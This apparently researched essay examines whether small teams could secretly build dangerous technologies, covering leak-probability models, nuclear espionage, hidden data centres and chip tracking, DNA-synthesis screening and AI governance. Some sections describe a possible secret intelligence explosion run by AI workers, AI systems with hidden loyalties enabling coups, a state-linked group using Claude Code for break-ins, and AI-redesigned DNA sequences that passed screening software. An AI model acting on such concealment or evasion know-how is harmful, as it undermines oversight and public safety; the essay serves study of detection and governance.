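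Progress in language models can test Byrnes's first claim without waiting for a new discovery. If a language model founded a company and brought it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, it would pass Byrnes's own test for AGI, and the claim would be false. Steady progress on long projects with less and less human help would gradually count against the claim. A long halt in that progress, despite much larger training runs, would make another method more plausible but would not show that it was cheap.

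A new method might also appear but remain beyond a small team's reach. If its first useful version needed a large data centre and several years of refinement, Byrnes would be right that another method would follow language models, and Greenblatt would be right that organisations with large data centres would use it first.

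## How secret projects are discovered

A small team that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous technology would still have to finish before anyone stopped it. Outsiders mostly learn of secret projects when someone talks or when the things a project has built or bought are noticed. A team of ten has few people who could talk and, for some technologies, would build or buy very little that outsiders could notice.

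### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but the same reasoning applies to a secret project. In its simplest form, his model gives the chance *P* that somebody exposes the secret as

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*Npt*)

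Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, *p* is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, and *t* is the number of years. *Npt* is the expected number of exposures over that period, and *e*^(−*Npt*) is the chance of none. The model assumes that people leak independently and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, ends the secret. It leaves out discovery by outsiders.

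Grimes's lowest estimate of the chance that any one participant will expose a secret in a given year is about four in a million. At that rate, a secret shared by ten people has a 0.02 per cent chance of being exposed within five years. For 100,000 people over the same period, the chance is 86 per cent.

Grimes's published formula is slightly different. It calculates the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and uses this as the yearly rate of exposure, so that *P* = 1 − *e*^(−φ*t*). For ten people the result is the same, but for 100,000 it falls to 81 per cent. Because φ can't exceed 1, even a conspiracy of millions would take three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, which seems too long. By his figures, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure, and about 1,250 could keep one for ten years at the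 same risk.

### The three scandals behind the estimate

Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. In the simple version of the model, this gives *p* = ln 2/(*Nt*).

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | *p*, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the collection of internet data by America's National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
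| The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the estimated leak rate, *p*, would be about a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large head counts to get a rate that favoured the conspirators but still made the Moon-landing conspiracy theory look absurd. His figure is therefore a reasonable lower bound for his own argument, but a poor estimate of how safe a small team's secret is.

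The choice of cases creates an error in the opposite direction. The philosopher Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the ones that never did. A sample of exposed secrets makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Grimes accepts that this could bias his estimate but thinks his inflated head counts more than make up for it. He may be right, though he has no data on secrets that were kept. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same rate, so it adds no new evidence about how often people talk.

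The cases also fit the model badly. Hagen cites another philosopher, M Dentith, who noted that the people who exposed the three scandals were employees who came across something they thought was wrong, not conspirators. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their results in medical journals. The number of people who might stumble on a secret this way depends on how an institution is organised, so its total staff is only a rough guide.

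The journalist Robbins (2017, *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*) complained that the sample contained no groups of 10 or 20 people. He also described a calculus error that made the calculated chance that a secret had already come out fall as the conspirators died. Grimes (2016, *Correction*) fixed the formula and noted that his main results still held because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

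The next table shows how much the answer depends on *p*. All figures are for five years and use the simple formula. The last row uses an invented rate, for comparison.

| Chance of exposure per person per year | 10 people | 400 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.02% | 0.8% | 86% |
| 245 in a million | 1.2% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

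South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is a rare test of the model, because the government itself revealed the secret. By Armscor's account, about 400 staff had kept it for 16 years. For a project of that size and length, the model gives a 2.5 per cent chance of exposure at the lowest leak rate and 79 per cent at the highest. One case isn't enough to show which rate is closer to the truth, and people who build weapons for a state at odds with much of the world may be unusually discreet.

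The assumption of independence is probably the weakest part of the model for a small team. Ten people who chose one another may trust each other far more than ten random NSA employees would, but each of them knows the whole plan, and one serious quarrel could give several of them a reason to talk at once.

A project can also succeed before it is discovered. Hagen credits the philosopher David Coady with observing that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin in Matsumoto and was still free to attack the Tokyo underground the following year.

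### Leaks and spies in the Manhattan Project

Several newspapers printed information about the Manhattan Project before August 1945, and many Washington insiders knew that the army was working on an atomic weapon. Yet the project is still the usual example of a huge secret that held. The head of America's wartime censorship office called it the best-kept single secret of the war, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*.

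The Manhattan Project's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which someone had passed secret information to an unauthorised person, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to an official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental.

If the workforce had stayed at its 1944 peak of about 125,000 for three full years, 1,500 leaks would mean one leak a year for every 250 people, about a thousand times Grimes's lowest rate. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that *p* has to count only leaks that expose the secret. People let things slip fairly often, and most of what they let slip goes no further or makes no sense to whoever hears it. At the Manhattan Project's rate, a team of ten would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak in five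 years. The chance of a leak reaching somebody who understood it and acted on it would be much smaller.

The Americans hid the Manhattan Project from Germany and Japan better than they hid it from the Soviet Union. German and Japanese scientists heard rumours, but neither country's spies got inside the project, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history by the United States Department of Energy. The Soviet Union first heard about plans for an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its organisation to build one. The information probably came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass later passed on information from Los Alamos, where all three worked at the same time without knowing of one another's spying.

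The device that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 had almost the same design as the one the Americans had tested in 1945. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Yet the American project's security officers believed they had kept the secret. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, which claims that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. People who keep a secret often misjudge whether it has leaked, and the same must be true of a small team.

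Most of the Soviet sources were volunteers who acted out of political conviction. One visitor, whom Soviet intelligence could never identify, left a package of secret papers at the consulate in New York. A small team can choose its members more carefully than an army can, but careful selection would not have excluded Fuchs, whose scientific work was excellent.

Without a spy's help, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. The silence of an entire field is much easier to spot than that of one person. Nobody will notice if an unknown researcher publishes nothing. If a well-known researcher stops publishing, colleagues may wonder why, but they will usually think of illness, teaching or a new job.

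### Replacing staff with AI

If leaks come from people, a project that uses AI agents instead of staff should have fewer leaks. At the FBI scandal's leak rate per person, a project with 1,000 people has a 71 per cent chance of exposure in five years, and one with ten people has a 1.2 per cent chance. This helps only if agents can do the work of the other 990 people, and so far they are much better at programming than at open-ended research.

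*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal essay from 2025, applies this reasoning to AI companies. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve so fast that they soon surpass people in every important field. The essay describes a very small group of scientists directing thousands of AI workers. A company can watch these workers more closely than human ones, and they can't resign or go to a newspaper. The essay considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

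The essay also lists reasons the secret might not hold. A company may need customers to help improve its models and a growing business to attract investors. Foreign intelligence agencies might discover the project no matter what the company did. Some employees would still know about it, and data centres are hard to hide.

The best reply is that most of the data centres would already exist when the explosion began, and a building full of chips looks the same from outside whether the chips are used to serve customers or for the company's own research. If the process took only a few months, outsiders would have little time to notice a change. Money is a harder problem. The author's main guess for the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, within a range from $70 million to $2 trillion. The author suggests that a company could raise it partly by selling weaker models.

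A leak might not help much. If an employee announced that an intelligence explosion had begun, many people would take it for the kind of exaggeration they often hear from AI companies. One commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as research outputs, logs or extensive internal correspondence. AI systems working as staff could make such proof easier to find because their work leaves more records than conversations between people in a corridor, provided the company keeps the records and an investigator can get access to them.

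Another commenter doubted that there would be a sudden jump and expected competition from cheap, slightly weaker models to reduce the value of any lead. The commenter also pointed out that if only one or two companies could make such a jump, governments would at least know which companies to watch.

The essay therefore says less about small teams than it may seem to. A handful of people inside a company might keep the secret, but they would be using the company's chips, money and reputation. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a more dangerous form of this situation. People trying to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and other staff, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI might do their work instead. The report warns about AI systems that obey an institution's leader rather than its rules, people who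 secretly build loyalties into a model, and leaders who keep the strongest models for themselves.

Finding a secret group inside a known organisation mainly means auditing that organisation, which has an address, a payroll and a power supply. A private team, however, has to come to somebody's attention first.

### What AI companies can see

If a private team uses an AI model hosted by a company, that company may also discover the project. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company can examine what its customers ask for and what the model does in response.

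In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using Claude for espionage. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each attack. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

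In this case, a few operators directed a campaign that would once have needed a larger team, as optimists about small teams expect. But their use of the tool that saved them labour also exposed them, though only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Outside security researchers complained that the report gave too little technical detail for them to check its claims. The report also doesn't show what share of such users a provider catches, because the ones it misses don't appear in its reports.

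Hacking is also easier to recognise than most secret work. Apart from security testing, there are few innocent reasons to ask a model to break into a bank. Someone who asks for help with a new method of training AI, however, looks like thousands of students and engineers. Providers have the same difficulty with biology because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments, as the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 showed. Providers also cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

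### Nuclear sites found and missed

Physical traces have mattered most in the search for secret nuclear programmes, because making fissile material requires a sizeable plant. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had admitted to the plant a few days earlier in a letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. American officials said Western intelligence agencies had been following the project for years. The plant, now known as Fordow, had not yet enriched any uranium.

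Iraq's nuclear programme is the best-known case of inspectors missing a secret project. During the 1980s, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong, but it had little authority to look elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret enrichment programme with thousands of staff. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Inspectors learned about it partly from a defector. Governments have since given the IAEA broader rights in many countries.

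A decade later, American and British intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion they concluded that the country had active weapons programmes, but investigators later found none. Searching harder for hidden projects also produces more false alarms.

Even so, the record is fairly discouraging for a small team that wanted to make fissile material. Iraq escaped notice, but it had the resources of a state and controlled access to its territory. South Africa's staff may have kept quiet, but the superpowers still saw its preparations for a nuclear test. A private group would have to build a plant in a country whose government had strong reasons to stop it.

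### How small a data centre can escape notice

AI projects have no such minimum size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a hidden computing facility must be to become too hard to find. Their answer assumes a future treaty that limits advanced AI and assigns someone to enforce it.

The table combines their findings with the assumptions used earlier for GPT-4. The rent, at $2 per chip per hour, only indicates the scale of the cost, because rented chips sit in a provider's building and leave records there.

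| H100 chips | Power | Rent per year | Time to train GPT-4 | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | $1.75 billion | 6 days | A very large power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | $175 million | 58 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | $17.5 million | 19 months | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
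| 100 | About 0.1 MW | $1.75 million | 16 years | Nothing distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per chip. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw nearly 130 megawatts, as much electricity as a fair-sized town uses.

Cooling equipment is what gives away a large data centre on a satellite image. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A facility with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, so a row of cooling towers beside it looks out of place. A facility with 1,000 chips can use ordinary air-cooled equipment, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

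Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They stress that this is a single piece of open research that tested few small sites. Intelligence agencies may do better, and can combine satellite images with other sources.

Electricity records can help inspectors find computers that are training a model, because these draw power at a steady rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power. Inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, since there are only an estimated 335 to 1,325 in the world. To find sites as small as 0.1 megawatts, they would have to search 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres and the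 millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power. If a search of a million businesses wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent sites to check.

All these estimates are for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with concealment, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed, although this becomes less likely as the site gets larger. Concealment at that scale matters for states and large companies but not for a lone actor, because the projects one person could pay for are already small enough to be hard to detect without it.

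For now, projects too small for satellites to detect are also limited in what they can do. A hundred H100s would need 16 years to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. A job that size takes 10,000 chips 58 days. But if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 100 chips will be able to do it in the same time in a little over four years. If it falls sixfold a year, that will take about two and a half years. Dangerous projects would then be too small for satellites to detect.

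Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and some proposed rules already set limits below it. The strictest limit in the eight proposals they compare is in a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100 H100s could reach in under ten months. The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, but no method of searching from outside could find every such group.

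### Following the chips

Because of these limits, some researchers would rather track chips than look for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect and partly because so few companies make advanced chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so the size of any one building is less informative. In the simplest version of their plan, inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed.

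The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three firms supply the special memory. Inspectors could in principle follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre they already monitor. Unlike satellite searches, this would remain useful as projects got smaller, because inspectors would track each chip separately.

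The chips that people already own are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would still be missing after a thorough search. A small team would need perhaps a hundred of those. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis also leaves out gaming graphics cards, on which Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might one day run.

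This is a plan for a treaty that doesn't exist yet. In many countries, a private buyer can buy or rent a few H100s without telling any inspector, though the seller or cloud provider will have a record. Some proposals would make providers check who their customers are and what they want the chips for. Those checks could catch a careless customer or one already under suspicion, but a team renting eight chips would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary start-up.

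### People again

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could enforce a ban on research itself. He works at MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so he has no obvious reason to understate what enforcement could achieve. Scher calls computing on the scale of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. That scale is enough for about half of the improvements that Barnett studied. Scher also considers chips and data centres the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint.

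Many of the 28 possible measures he lists therefore concern people. He estimates that a few tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview or watch. He suggests rewarding informants, as an American programme does for reports of financial fraud. That programme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Investigators with a warrant could search for notes and experiment logs, since researchers need to record what they have tried.

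Scher expects a ban to cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mostly because people would obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. It also covers the whole field, and the people who carried on would be the most determined. He thinks rogue academics and others with few resources would progress slowly, or through an entirely new method, if at all. Some would reveal themselves by publishing results or holding meetings, because they believed in their work.

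These methods work less well against one person than against ten. A lone actor has no colleagues who could inform on the project, only family, friends and suppliers who may see part of it. The list of people to watch is also based on today's experts. If AI systems come to do most of the research, as Scher thinks they may within several years, the person directing them might not be on that list.

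## What follows when many people can act

Any search for secret projects will miss some of them. How much that matters depends on how many people could start one, because a risk that is negligible for each person becomes large when enough people carry it. If *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has the same independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance *P* of at least one catastrophe that year is

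*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose that *p* is one in a million.

| Capable actors | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 million | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% | Almost 100% |

The last row has more people than the first, but they are no worse as people. The second row roughly matches Byrnes's "tens of thousands" of actors who could build a brain-like AI once the method was public.

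While *Np* is far below 1, *P* is close to *Np*, so halving the number of capable people roughly halves the risk. With ten million capable people, halving the number still leaves a yearly risk of 99.3 per cent. Keeping a capability from spreading therefore reduces the risk most while few people have it.

### Skill, motive and opportunity

Real people are neither identical nor independent. Unequal chances make little difference by themselves, because *P* depends almost entirely on the sum of everyone's chances. If a thousand of the ten million each had a one in 100 chance and the rest had none, *P* would still be over 99.99 per cent.

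The number of people with the skill matters less than whether they also have a motive and an opportunity. If one person in a million wants to cause a catastrophe and 10,000 people know how, the expected number who are willing and able is 0.01. That assumes the motive is as common among skilled people as among everyone else. It may be rarer, since a scientific career takes years to build and most people don't want to throw one away. Most of the people in Binder's data on chemical and biological plots had little relevant skill. But people with a motive can acquire the skill or recruit others who have it, as Aum Shinrikyo did. And if the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he had the skill and the laboratory long before he had any wish to misuse them.

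Dropping the assumption of independence can change the answer greatly. Suppose a feared technology has a 10 per cent chance of working, and that if it works, each actor has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it in a year. On average, *p* is still one in a million. With ten million actors, however, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent instead of 99.99 per cent, because a method that doesn't work fails for everyone. Actors can also affect one another. A first attack might inspire imitators, or it might frighten governments into imposing controls that stop the next one.

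### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea further. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed researchers would have wondered why, and some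 would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. Confiscating the materials would have been hardly more practical, since they were everywhere. In the more optimistic of Bostrom's two endings, many cities are destroyed or abandoned, nobody uses electricity, and the police raid private homes.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis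 is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Nick Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The threat of punishment would not deter them, so the outcome depends on how many of them have the means to do it.

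Bostrom describes a world in which five semi-skilled people could make one small, bulky nuclear weapon in a year. He thinks that might not threaten civilisation, because most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead take a year to produce a disease that killed billions, he expects that civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would need to succeed. A technology too difficult for one person can therefore endanger the whole world if a single use does enough harm.

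### What could be done about it

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, very effective policing to stop attacks before they happen, and effective global governance. He thinks a general halt to invention would be unrealistic and ruinous, but he supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Bostrom expects little benefit from changing people's motives. By the formula at the start of this section, halving the number of willing attackers should halve a small risk, but Bostrom thinks a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent is more plausible, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. If a single attacker could end civilisation, cutting the number from 8,000 to 4,000 would not help, and if it took a million attackers, neither number would be enough. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere within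 six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a change of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, orders of magnitude, so it alters the outcome in about 0.3/6, or 5 per cent, of cases.

That leaves policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Every country would need something equally reliable, because an attacker could otherwise work from a country that refused. Governments might have only hours or days between a dangerous discovery and its first use, so he suggests they could build such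 a system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

Bostrom lists many objections himself. A despot could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could persecute people with unpopular beliefs, and everyone might become more cautious and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no rival state would be left to show a better way. He also quotes a critic's warning that a network of home cameras, even one that officials had used scrupulously for years, would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

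False alarms are another problem. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand over a year, it would flag about eight million innocent people to find perhaps 8,000 dangerous ones. The officers could clear most of them quickly, but only by looking into their private lives. The system would also give its operators great power over everybody else, so it would reduce the danger from many weak actors but increase the danger from a few strong ones.

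Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, poison, germs, hacking or anything else. He also thinks that reasoning about policy from very unlikely but extreme scenarios may go badly, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". His request for data is fair, and the attacks in Binder's collection show no sign of a black ball. But the hypothesis is about inventions that don't exist yet, and a record of earlier attacks can't rule them out. Hanson's objection is a stronger argument against building the Panopticon now than against the hypothesis itself.

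### Bergal's version for AI

Asya Bergal, writing for the research project AI Impacts, applied the idea to AI. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. She thinks this is particularly likely under four conditions:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
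- Progress depends on better software more than on compute.
- Individuals' access to compute grows quickly, and unsafe AGI needs only a fairly simple extension of existing methods.
- Organisations can't keep their software secret for long.

Bergal was extrapolating from the machine learning of 2020, when small teams could reproduce large organisations' impressive results soon afterwards and with far fewer resources. Her second condition fits Byrnes's brain-like AI much better than it fits language models. The condition about secrecy has held up well, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. With open-weight models, people who could never build an unsafe AI may also be able to download one, a possibility her main scenario leaves out.

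Bergal mentioned a related scenario in which somebody builds a safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from unsafe ones built soon afterwards. The order of invention would then matter less than whether defence is easier than attack. She wasn't sure that her own scenario deserved separate attention, and asked readers what might make it less likely. She suggested serious investment in information security.

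### When everyone means well

When many people can act, they can cause harm even if none of them wants to. In *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all care about the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. They show that if each member decides alone, someone will take the action more often than is best. Schubert (2022) lists examples on the Effective Altruism Forum, including leaks about weapons technology and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

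An invented example shows why. Suppose ten scientists each discover the same dangerous result and have to decide whether to publish it. Publishing would in fact do harm, with a value of −1, but each scientist's estimate of the value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One scientist alone has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

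1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

and one publication is enough. If the ten averaged their estimates and followed the result, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 0.08 per cent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

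Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases, and describe three ways to apply it. For instance, a group could talk before anyone acts, or hold a vote. Such procedures don't help a secret team, because it can't ask outsiders for their opinions without revealing itself. Its members may also share the same errors, because they chose one another.

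Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends acting alone, notes that even the paper concedes that the historical record does not clearly support its principle. Some of the people who exposed the scandals in Grimes's study acted against their institutions' wishes, and few people now regret that they did. By the same arithmetic as before, if publishing would do good, with a value of +1, and any of the ten scientists could veto it, the chance that all ten approved would be only 18 per cent. The case for conformity is therefore strongest when a mistake would be very harmful and impossible to undo, as with a weapon design or the release of a dangerous AI model.

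### Fissile material

Governments can also limit what people can do by controlling an input they need. This works best when the input is scarce, few places produce it, and officials can count it. Fissile material fits because making it takes large plants and inspectors can measure it.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must place its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The government declares what it has, and inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The safeguards are mainly meant to detect whether a state is diverting material to weapons. Each government is responsible for protecting its material from thieves. A separate convention, strengthened by an amendment that took effect in 2016, sets standards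 for this protection.

Control of nuclear material would fail if insiders stole some from a poorly guarded site, or if a state hid a plant, as Iraq did. It would fail more generally if enrichment became so cheap and compact that a small group could do it unnoticed. Bostrom would discourage research that might make this possible, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for the danger.

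### DNA orders

Biologists often order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can check the order and the customer's identity before making anything. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants to prevent would-be attackers from finding out which of the remaining suppliers might fill their orders.

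American rules on nucleic acid screening have changed several times. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of research funding. The White House's April 2024 version of that condition, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, applied to government-funded life sciences. An executive order in May 2025 then required departments to revise or replace it, which left the rules in doubt.

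On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

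It is enforced only through federal funding, so it doesn't cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. Someone working alone with private money will be screened only if the supplier screens everybody, as many do voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at one such supplier, explains that this may not last because screening is expensive and a competitor that skips it may win the order.

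Congress could close this gap. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Department of Commerce require all gene-synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter in favour of a legal requirement (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the Senate bill with one from the House and pass the result.

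American law can't bind a supplier that does all its business elsewhere. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that American rules might still spread, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives other experts' reservations. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, while many older ones remain in use, and that synthesis is not the only way to alter DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. The screening software also needs constant maintenance, because whoever screens orders has to keep finding flaws before an attacker does. According to Hindustan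 Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned sequences could get past the software in computer tests, and companies repaired the flaw before the study appeared.

Screening would also not affect practical laboratory work, which is where Aum's biologists failed. But it would put another obstacle in front of people who have that skill, who are the most likely to succeed.

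### AI chips and training runs

Governments can control AI chips mainly because so few companies can make them. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the terms several times. These rules are meant to slow rival states and their companies, and they do little to stop a private team that needs only a few chips.

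Other laws set requirements based on the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Unlike the draft treaty, neither law sets a maximum size for training runs.

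A compute threshold is easy to state and spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it measures danger only indirectly. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less compute than the European threshold and training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower on Epoch's index. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities, but someone has to notice those capabilities first.

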